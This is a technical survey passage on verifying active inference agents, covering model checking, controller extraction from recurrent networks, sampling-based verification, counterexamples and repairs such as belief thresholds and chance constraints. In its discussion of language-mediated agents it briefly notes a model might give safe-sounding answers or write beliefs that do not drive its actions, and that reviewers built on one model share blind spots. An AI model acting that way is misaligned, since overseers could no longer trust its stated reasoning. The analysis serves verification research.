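Once the weights are frozen, the chain is small. In the more accurate of the two versions Pazem and colleagues tested, the agent keeps a set of candidate clones that fit the current observation. It moves each candidate along a randomly chosen edge and drops those that don't fit the next observation. If none remain, it starts again with all the clones that fit that observation. Three clones form seven non-empty sets, so with nine cells the chain has at most 63 states. Because the agent's update is random, the program that builds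 the chain has to list every possible outcome with its probability. A checker could then analyse the deployed agent exactly.

Pazem and colleagues instead used simulation, and found that agents directly below the food needed 1.5 steps on average to reach it. They suggest that these agents start with the wrong candidate half of the time, which a model checker could test. Some of the trained agents never learned an accurate model, so a result for one agent does not carry over to another.

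The graph is easier to label than a neural network. In a trained grid agent, Pazem and colleagues could match every clone to a single cell, so "the agent believes it is next to the food" still has a clear meaning. But the clones acquire their meanings during training, so a verifier has to label them again for each agent. The verifier also has to check the sign in the softmax, because Pazem and colleagues reverse it during an initial exploration phase so that the agent favours actions with *high* expected free energy.

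### Networks that output a belief

Amortised inference replaces the belief update with a trained neural network. In *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019), the agent's network takes an observation and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian belief in a single pass. This takes much less computation than a separate optimisation for each observation, and it works for observations, such as images, that are too large for an A array.

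The network's inputs determine how much this complicates the chain. The network in *Scaling active inference* uses only the latest observation, so the belief does not depend on earlier ones. The network in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* also takes the previous hidden state, a vector of four real numbers sampled from a Gaussian. That agent could reach infinitely many memory states in a single step, even if its sensor had only two readings.

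The network's output may also be far from the Bayesian posterior. Training minimises average free energy, and a large error on rare observations barely changes that average. Suppose the network gives a belief in "clear" of 0.8 instead of 0.2 on 1% of its images. This raises the average free energy by about 0.008 nats, but the crossing agent would cross after almost all of those images. The three tasks that Tschantz and colleagues report don't test for such errors, because the agent could observe the full state in all of them.

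At each decision, their planner samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, keeps the best 100, and samples again around those, for ten rounds. The resulting action is random, and a verifier can only estimate its distribution because there is no formula for it. If the deployed agent resets its random seed before each decision, the planner always gives the same action for the same belief, and a program can look that action up.

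A network's size doesn't prevent model checking if the network has no memory and its environment has finitely many states. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker query the network in each reachable state and build the chain from its outputs. In one example, a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons plays a climbing game with falling obstacles. The chain has 40,960 states and took 1,313 seconds to build and check, compared with 0.4 seconds for the game without the network. The result applies to the deployed network if the model of the game is correct.

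The climbing game also shows how much choosing actions randomly can matter. The player has probability 0 of colliding with an obstacle if it always takes the network's most probable action, but probability 1 of eventually colliding if it samples from the network's action probabilities.

### Replacing a perception network with an error table

A real camera can produce far more images than a program could list, so a verifier can replace the camera and the perception network with a table of measured error rates. Engineers collect images for each true state, run the network on them, and record how often it gives each answer. These frequencies become the observation probabilities in the environment model. The sensor in the crossing example is already modeled this way.

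The network's outputs have to fall into a finite number of groups. If it outputs a belief as a number, the engineers can sort the beliefs into ranges, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and give each action probability an interval that holds for every belief in the range.

The table assumes that errors depend only on the true state. This assumption often fails for cameras, because whatever causes an error in one image is usually still there in the next. Suppose an agent crosses only after two "clear" readings in a row, and the network misreads 20% of images of hazardous paths. If the errors are independent, the agent gets two false readings on 4% of hazardous paths. Now suppose 20% of hazardous paths have glare, and the network misreads 90% of images with glare and 2.5% of those without. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the agent gets two false readings on 16% of hazardous paths.

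The verifier can fix this by adding glare to the environment model as another hidden variable, with its own row in the table. This works only for causes that someone has thought of and measured. Even with a complete table, the guarantee covers a statistical substitute for the perception network, though the rest of the agent can still be the deployed code.

### Hidden states without names

In the crossing example, the designer decided that one hidden state means "hazardous path". Hidden states that a network learns for itself have no such labels. *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* describes an agent that must drive a car up a hill and observes the car's position, with noise, but not its velocity. Its hidden state consists of four numbers, and training determined what they represent. To give the agent a goal, the researchers drove the simulated car to the top by hand,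 read off the four numbers there, and used a Gaussian around them as the preferred state.

A verifier can still use labels that refer to the true state, such as "the car is at the top", because they come from the environment model. But it can no longer compute how often the agent is sure of something false, because that requires labels that refer to the agent's beliefs, which no longer work.

A program can recover some of these labels. The agent in the car example has a second network that predicts the position from the hidden state, so a program can compute whether the agent expects to be near the top. The agent has no such network for velocity, because it never observes velocity. A verifier could train a classifier to estimate the velocity from the hidden state, but the classifier's errors would affect the results. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time and the agent is wrong about its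 direction only 1% of the time, most of the reported mistakes would come from the classifier.

Learned hidden states also make preferences harder to adjust. The car's agent has no separate entry for a crash that a designer could lower. Its preferences consist of four preferred numbers and a width, which the researchers set to 1. According to the paper, the width affects how the agent weighs its goal against uncertainty. If the width is too small, the agent ignores uncertainty, and if it is too large, the agent may settle near the goal without reaching it.

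### Extracting a controller from a network

For a network with memory, a verifier can again check a finite-state controller that imitates it. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called Lexpop that does this in three steps:

1. Lexpop trains a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a vector of real numbers, by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the POMDP.
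2. It records the network's observations and actions over many runs and fits a finite-state controller to them.
3. Storm combines this controller with the POMDP and computes its exact value.

Hudák and colleagues tried two ways of fitting the controller. Alergia, an older algorithm, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches when the network's behaviour after them is statistically indistinguishable. Their own method, SIG, trains a second network whose memory can take only a fixed number of values. It then queries this network for every combination of memory value and observation, which gives the controller's table directly.

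The experiments compare the original network's average result in simulation with the verified value of the extracted controllers. Higher is better in every row, and the last two rows are probabilities:

| Problem | States | Original network, simulated | Alergia controller, verified | SIG controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| Rock sampling | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
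| Network scheduling | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| Evading a pursuer | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The SIG controllers needed only three memory states on average. Training took about 23 minutes, and extraction took between 2 and 8 minutes. On the drone problem, a leading POMDP solver that searches for controllers directly reached only 0.40 in half an hour. Lexpop can therefore produce verified controllers for much larger problems than those in earlier sections.

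As with CPLUS, the verified value applies to the extracted controller. It applies to the network only as far as a verifier can bound how often the two disagree. Without such a bound, a designer who deploys the network has only an estimate from 512 simulated runs. For a success probability of 0.61, these runs leave a 95% margin of about 0.04, larger than the gap between the network and the controller. Even with similar average results, the two could still behave differently.

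The extracted controller can match the network less closely for families of environments. In one such problem, the gap between them widened as training improved the network. Hudák and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of memory states, because the second network matched the original when they let it keep a continuous memory.

None of these experiments used an active inference agent, but both extraction methods need only a record of observations and actions, so they should work for one. They also suit softmax agents better than CPLUS does, because the extracted controllers can choose actions at random. But the record can miss very rare actions. At precision 4, the crossing agent crosses about once in 10 million decisions after a "hazard" reading, so a record of 100,000 such decisions would have a 99% chance of containing no crossing. Alergia estimates probabilities from the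 record. From a record with no crossings, it would produce a controller that never crosses after a "hazard" reading, and Storm would report that this controller meets a "never" requirement that the real agent violates.

### Sampling the network's memory

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, test the original network instead of a substitute. Their method, RNN-ProVe, takes a situation, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle, and estimates what share of the network's possible memories would make it choose an unwanted action there. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so they estimate it as follows:

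1. During training, RNN-ProVe records the environment's state together with the network's memory vector.
2. It trains a classifier to tell which memory vectors can really occur in a given state.
3. It samples a large number of random memory vectors and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
4. It runs the network on each of these and counts the unwanted actions.

The classifier makes a big difference. Marzari and Marchesini tested networks that steer a robot around obstacles on three grids, with a million samples for each estimate. The comparison method calculates the share from bounds on the network's outputs:

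| Grid | Without the classifier | RNN-ProVe, with stated margin | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% ± 1.0 | 1.4% in 223 s |
| 8 by 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% ± 1.1 | 13.0% in 1,051 s |
| 16 by 16 | 4.9% | 0.8% ± 2.6 | no result in 45 minutes |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds for each estimate, not counting the time to train the classifier. The networks were small, with memories of 4, 8 and 12 numbers.

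RNN-ProVe gives every possible memory the same weight, however often it occurs, so its percentages are not the probability that the robot will do something wrong. On a hazardous path, for example, the crossing agent without randomness can have two beliefs at its second decision, 0.8 and 0.2. It crosses only when its belief is 0.8, so half of its possible memories lead to a crash, but it has that belief in only 20% of cases. A safety requirement normally concerns the 20%, which RNN-ProVe does not estimate.

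The stated margins also seem to be wrong. The theorem behind them applies to unwanted memories as a share of *all* memory vectors, including impossible ones, but the reported percentages are shares of the vectors that the classifier accepted. On the 8-by-8 grid, the classifier accepted about 110,000 of the million samples. The reported 13.4% of these is only about 1.5% of all samples, so the two shares differ by far more than the stated margin of 1.1 percentage points.

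The estimates may still be good. On the smallest grid, Marzari and Marchesini could determine exactly which memories were possible, and the comparison method then gave 1.44%, while RNN-ProVe gave 1.42%. This agreement is better evidence than the theorem, but it comes from a network with a memory of four numbers. On the largest grid, the classifier was wrong 1.6% of the time. If it wrongly accepted that share of the random samples, about 13% of the accepted memories would be impossible, which could easily distort an estimate of 0.8%.

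RNN-ProVe is therefore most useful for finding situations where a network is unreliable. On the 8-by-8 grid, it mapped the cells where many memories lead to a collision, although the networks had scored well in training. The evidence comes from the deployed network but covers only a sample of its memories. To estimate the probability of failure over a whole run, a verifier can simulate the complete agent, using the numbers of runs given earlier.

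### Beliefs and preferences written in English

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes replacing the numbers in A, B, C and D with sentences. A large language model would write these sentences, update them after each observation, and rank plans by reasoning in words about expected free energy. Several such agents would form a hierarchy, in which higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones and humans set the preferences at the top.

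Wen argues that this would make the system transparent, because people could read its beliefs and goals, and describes preferences in numeric arrays as "no more transparent than neural network weights". That description is wrong for small models. From the crossing agent's two numbers, a program can derive that the agent will still cross at a 31% crash risk. The sentence "cross if you can, but avoid crashes" is easier to read but doesn't specify an acceptable risk. The risk depends on how the language model interprets the sentence, and only testing can show what it is.

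An agent's readable beliefs may also not be the ones that determine its actions. Wen raises this problem for Constitutional AI, where a model might learn to give safe-sounding responses without behaving safely. The same objection applies to a language model that writes down its beliefs and then chooses a plan.

As a safeguard, Wen proposes that the model interpret free energy through two formulas and revise its reasoning until the interpretations agree. But the formulas are algebraically equal for every belief, including a false one, so comparing the interpretations can reveal an inconsistency in the reasoning but cannot show that the belief is right.

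The hierarchy is supposed to provide "compositional safety", since errors in a lower agent could not spread without approval from a higher one. How much this helps depends on how often the higher agent notices an error, and Wen gives no measurements of that. If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors, only 0.25% get past both when their misses are independent, but 5% still do if the reviewers run on the same language model and miss the same errors. Wen describes the paper's predictions as hypothetical and lists the assumption that natural language improves transparency among the open problems.

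A closed-loop chain for such an agent would have to include all the text that can affect its next action. Even a memory of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 has $10^{60}$ possible contents, so building the chain is out of the question. A verifier could, however, treat the language model as a black box and measure its choices. For the crossing example, the earlier formula gives the crash probability from three numbers: how often the agent crosses without a reading, after "clear" and after "hazard". If a language model did so in 1%, 90% and 2% of trials, the result would be

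$$0.5 \cdot 0.01 + 0.99 \cdot (0.1 \cdot 0.9 + 0.4 \cdot 0.02) \approx 0.102$$

which narrowly exceeds the limit of 0.10. This result covers a substitute built from a sample of the model's choices. It assumes that those choices depend only on the reading, so the verifier would have to repeat the trials if anyone changed the wording of the prompt.

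## Changing an agent that fails the check

The crossing agent crashes with probability 0.097 at precision 4, just inside a limit of 0.10. If the designer tightens the limit to 0.05, the agent fails, and the designer has to find out why before deciding what to change. (The figures for the crossing example are again hand calculations.)

### The paths behind a failure

One run is enough to refute a requirement that something always holds. PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties* gives the example `A [ G "inv" ]`, which requires "inv" to hold on every path. If the requirement is false, PRISM generates a path to a state where "inv" fails, and that path may be very unusual. If the designer required the crossing agent never to crash, PRISM could return the run in which the agent reads "hazard", crosses anyway and crashes, which happens about once in 25 million runs.

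A set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than 0.05 is needed to show that a probability exceeds 0.05. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) defines a counterexample as such a set. The smallest counterexample has the fewest possible paths and, among sets of that size, the highest total probability. The paper's method sets the length of each transition to the negative logarithm of its probability, so the most probable path is the shortest. A shortest-path algorithm can then list paths in order of length until their total probability exceeds the limit. A separate algorithm has to do this after the check. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) reports that no algorithm at the time could produce a probabilistic counterexample during model checking.

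The crossing agent can crash in three ways:

| Path on a hazardous crossing | Probability at precision 4 | Probability at precision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| look, read "clear", cross | 0.0954 | 0.056 |
| cross without looking | 0.0012 | 0.091 |
| look, read "hazard", cross | 0.00000004 | 0.006 |

At precision 4, the first path alone has a probability above 0.05, so it is the smallest counterexample. At precision 1, the agent fails even the old limit of 0.10, and the smallest counterexample for that limit is the first two paths together.

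Larger chains can have enormous counterexamples. The agent from an earlier section has a 2-in-10-million chance of crossing at each step and crashes in half of its crossings, so it violates the requirement that the probability of a crash be at most 0.4. A counterexample needs about 8 million paths, each with a different wait before crossing. If the requirement is "below 0.5", no finite set of paths is enough, because their probabilities add up to 0.5 only in the limit. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) questions whether such a set can explain a failure to anyone.

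Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, group paths that behave alike except inside loops. The 8 million paths then form a single group, in which the agent waits for a while, crosses and crashes. Ábrahám and colleagues also describe critical subsystems, which are parts of the chain that exceed the limit on their own. For the crossing agent, four of the ten states are enough: the start, the hazardous path at belief 0.5, the hazardous path at belief 0.8, and the crash.

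Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, consider path sets and state sets of limited use for manual debugging. They instead look for the smallest set of commands in the PRISM listing that causes the violation, which Storm can compute. In the crossing listing, three of the six commands suffice: the start, the first decision on a hazardous path, and the second decision at belief 0.8. Such a set helps only if the commands correspond to parts of the agent that a designer recognises. If a program exports one command per state, the set is just a list of states.

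### From a path to its cause

A counterexample shows where the probability comes from, but the designer still has to work out which part of the agent is responsible. It helps to split the path's probability into factors. For the main path at precision 4, these are

$$\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{hazard}} \cdot \underbrace{0.9975}_{\text{agent looks}} \cdot \underbrace{0.2}_{\text{false reading}} \cdot \underbrace{0.957}_{\text{agent crosses}} \approx 0.0954$$

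The first and third factors come from the environment model, and the other two come from the agent. The agent already looks almost as often as it can, so only the last factor leaves much room for improvement. The agent crosses at a belief of 0.8 either because that belief is wrong or because the agent chooses badly given it. If the agent chooses badly, the cause could be its preferences, the information term or random choice.

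The designer can separate these causes by changing one part of the agent at a time and rebuilding the chain. The table shows the crash probabilities at precision 4, for the original sensor and for one that is right only 60% of the time:

| Change to the agent | Sensor 80% accurate | Sensor 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097 | 0.192 |
| Correct the likelihood (the A array) | 0.097 | 0.023 |
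| Remove the information term | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Remove the randomness | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Lower the crash preference from −6 to −10 | 0.047 | 0.095 |

With the original sensor, the likelihood is already correct, and only the stronger preference brings the agent under 0.05. With the poor sensor, only correcting the likelihood does. The main path is the same in both cases, so a designer who looked only at the path could easily blame the preferences when the A array is wrong. Comparing the false-reading factor with the agent's A array would also expose the error, since the agent assumes 0.2 and the environment model has 0.4.

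At precision 1, the most probable path is the blind crossing, although looking has the better score. This suggests that the agent crosses blind because its choice is partly random. Removing the randomness lowers the crash probability from 0.153 to 0.100.

These tests don't always identify a single cause. If two faults are each enough to violate the requirement, repairing only one changes the result very little.

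### Repairing the crossing agent

Lowering the crash preference changes one number in C. At belief 0.8, crossing now has an expected preference of $0.8 \cdot 2 - 0.2 \cdot 10 = -0.4$, and its score rises from −0.900 to −0.100. Lower scores are better, so looking, which still scores −0.126, is now slightly better than crossing, and the probability of crossing falls from 0.957 to 0.474.

The agent passes because it has become almost indifferent between crossing and looking. It crosses about half as often, but a fifth of its crossings still end in a crash. The probability of crossing successfully within two decisions falls from 0.383 to 0.190. Without randomness, this agent would never cross in the time available.

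Storm's feasibility mode can also search for a repair by looking through a region of parameter values for some that meet a given probability limit. The parameters here would be the crossing probabilities at the three beliefs rather than the preferences, because the softmax contains exponentials and Storm's parametric models need polynomials or ratios of polynomials. Since the agent almost never crosses at the other two beliefs, the probability of crossing at 0.8 has to be at most about 0.5. At precision 4, this requires a crash preference of about −9.9 or lower. Converting the probabilities back to preferences is necessary because the softmax ties the three probabilities together, and Storm might return a combination that no setting of the preferences can produce.

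The other repair is to add a rule, separate from the scores, that forbids the agent to cross while its belief in a clear path is below 0.9. The program removes "cross" from the options before it applies the softmax, so the action has probability zero. A softmax over all the options would always give it some positive probability. In an agent that plans several steps ahead, the rule should remove only the policies that begin with crossing. If it also removed "look, then cross", the agent would decide whether to look without taking into account that it might then cross successfully.

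With two decisions, the rule prevents every crash and every crossing, since one reading raises the belief only to 0.8. A third decision allows two readings, and two "clear" readings raise it to 0.94. The results at precision 4 are:

| Agent | Decisions | Crash, sensor 80% accurate | Success, sensor 80% accurate | Crash, sensor 60% accurate | Success, sensor 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
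| Original | 2 | 0.097 | 0.383 | 0.192 | 0.288 |
| Crash preference −10 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.190 | 0.095 | 0.142 |
| Belief of at least 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 3 | 0.098 | 0.397 | 0.196 | 0.296 |
| Crash preference −10 | 3 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.137 | 0.237 |
| Belief of at least 0.9 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.180 |

With a third decision, the agent with the stronger preference exceeds the limit of 0.05 again, because it may look again, get a second false "clear" reading and cross at belief 0.94. The belief rule leads to slightly fewer successful crossings but far fewer crashes. With the original sensor, about 6% of crossings under the belief rule end in a crash, compared with 14% under the stronger preference. The belief rule is clearly the better repair here if the robot has time for a second reading, but if it doesn't, the stronger preference at least gets it across sometimes.

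### What the belief rule guarantees

The belief rule also makes verification easier. With three decisions, any agent that follows the rule crashes with probability at most $0.5 \cdot 0.2^2 = 0.02$, whatever its preferences, precision or planning method. A checker can confirm this by allowing every action the rule permits and computing `Pmax`, the maximum crash probability.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the general idea as a safety envelope, a set of safe states that the agent must never leave, whatever policy it generates. The verifier then only has to check the small mechanism that enforces the envelope. For the crossing agent, this mechanism is a single comparison that prevents it from crossing while it is less than 90% sure. The designer wants the agent never to crash, but no rule about beliefs can guarantee that with a noisy sensor.

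If the agent's inference is exact and its generative model is correct, a belief of at least 0.9 means a crash risk of at most 10% per crossing, however many decisions the agent has. With the 60% sensor, about 31% of crossings end in a crash, even though the agent always obeys the rule. Giving the agent more time doesn't change that share, but it raises the total crash probability, because the agent can keep looking until misleading readings add up. The crash probability can reach 0.118 with five decisions and 0.222 with no deadline. The rule also depends on the code that computes the belief, so a faulty or approximate update can let the agent cross too early.

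### Chance-constrained active inference

van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, put the requirement into the inference itself. A chance constraint states that a future quantity $x$, such as a drone's height, must lie in a safe region $S$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ according to the agent's belief $q$:

$$\int_S q(x)\,dx \;\geq\; 1-\varepsilon$$

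Let $q_0$ be the belief the agent would hold without the constraint, and $\Phi$ the probability it gives to the safe region. For a single variable with the rest of the model fixed, free energy is, up to a constant, the divergence of $q$ from $q_0$. The task is to minimise this divergence subject to the constraint, which a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ adds to the objective:

$$L = D_{KL}(q \,\|\, q_0) - \eta\left(\int_S q(x)\,dx - (1-\varepsilon)\right)$$

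together with a term that keeps $q$ normalised. Setting the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to zero gives

$$q(x) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\eta}\, q_0(x) & \text{if } x \in S \\ q_0(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $q_0$ already meets the constraint, $\eta$ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the constraint holds with equality, which fixes $\eta$ and gives

$$q(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{\Phi}\, q_0(x) & \text{if } x \in S \\[2ex] \dfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\Phi}\, q_0(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

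For example, if the drone's uncorrected belief assigns 95% probability to safe heights and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the correction multiplies the safe part by 1.04 and the unsafe part by 0.2. Van de Laar and colleagues prove the same result for the Bethe free energy, a form of variational free energy that is a sum over the parts of a model.

The agent uses the rescaled belief as a target and adjusts its planned climbing speed until its prediction agrees with it. Rescaling alone does not change the drone's height. The rescaled belief assigns 99% probability to safe heights even if the drone cannot climb fast enough to reach them, so a verifier must not read it as a forecast.

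In the experiment, a simulated drone has to stay above height 1 with probability 0.99 at each step while a random vertical wind pushes it. The agent observes its height exactly, knows the true mean and variance of the wind, and plans one step ahead. Van de Laar and colleagues compared this constrained agent with one that has an ordinary goal, a Gaussian preference centred on height 2 with 1% of its probability below height 1, and ran each 10,000 times. The constrained agent's violation rate stayed mostly below 1%, while the goal-driven agent's was consistently above it. The goal-driven agent also pushed itself down whenever it was above height 2, which the constrained agent never did.

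Much of the difference in violations comes from the choice of goal. The test barely penalises control, so the goal-driven agent steers to an expected height of 2. With a wind variance of 0.2, this puts it below height 1 about 1.3% of the time. A goal centred on 2.04 would have reduced this to 1%. The constrained agent's main advantage is that it calculates this margin itself from the wind variance it is given, so a designer who updates that variance doesn't have to work out a new goal.

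The constraint applies to probabilities in the agent's own model. If the true wind variance were 0.4 and the agent still assumed 0.2, it would keep aiming for 2.04 and could drop below height 1 in 5% of steps, five times the permitted rate. Even if the model is correct, the constraint limits the risk at each step separately, so a drone that runs the full 1% risk every time has an 18% chance of at least one violation in 20 steps. Penalizing large control actions weakens the constraint further. Van de Laar and colleagues found that the drone stayed in violation for longer when they added such a penalty. A chance-constrained agent therefore needs a check against a separate environment model.

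The method also loses some of active inference's appeal, because the Bethe free energy lacks the information-seeking qualities of expected free energy. Van de Laar and colleagues acknowledge this and mention an extra term that could restore those qualities. Without that term, an agent would have no reason to look before crossing just to learn whether the path was safe.

### Typed policies

Smithe's structured active inference would rule out some bad policies before the agent scores them. In a standard agent, every action is available in every state, so any sequence of actions is a policy. Smithe lets the available actions depend on the state and calls a policy "typed" if each action is available in the state the previous one leads to. For a robot at a closed door, "open the door, walk through" is typed, but "walk through, open the door" is not, so a type checker can reject the second policy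 without running it.

Mathematically, Smithe describes the agent's interface as a polynomial

$$p = \sum_{i \in I} y^{\,p[i]}$$

where $I$ is the set of possible configurations and $p[i]$ is the set of inputs allowed in configuration $i$. For the agent's model of the world, those inputs are the agent's actions. A standard agent is the special case in which $p[i]$ is the same for every $i$. The belief rule for crossing would fit this form if the designer made "sure" and "unsure" separate configurations and allowed crossing only in the first.

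Type-checking could then establish that no valid policy crosses from the "unsure" configuration, but not how often the agent crashes, because crossings on clear and hazardous paths have the same type. It also relies on the model to determine which configuration an action leads to. If the real door is locked and the model omits locks, the policy "open the door, walk through" passes the type check but fails in practice.

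Even within the model, chance makes it less clear whether a plan is valid. If opening the door works only 90% of the time, "walk through" is a valid second step 90% of the time. A strict checker would have to reject the fixed sequence or require a plan with a branch for the closed door. Smithe notes that weights on transitions could represent a stochastic system, but does not give a procedure for checking policies in such a system against a probability limit.

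Smithe calls type-checking "a step towards formal verification", which seems right. Further steps would be to express goals and constraints as logical predicates, possibly in a quantitative temporal logic, and verify policies against them. The paper only sketches this logic and contains no implementation or worked verification. Smithe announced it in June 2024 as work in progress, with a full paper to "follow soon", but the full paper does not seem to have appeared by October 2026.

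Later work addresses related problems. *AutoBayes* (Smithe and Perin, 2025) shows how to build the belief update for a large model by combining updates for its parts, but leaves the implementation to future work. The combined update is exact if every part is exact. With approximate parts, it has the right structure but may still produce wrong beliefs. *A typed language for agent coordination* (2026) presents a working compiler for a language that describes how AI agents connect and communicate. The compiler checks that the connections are well formed and, within limits, that the agents cannot all end up waiting for one another (deadlock), but it could still accept a system containing an agent that crosses at the wrong moment.
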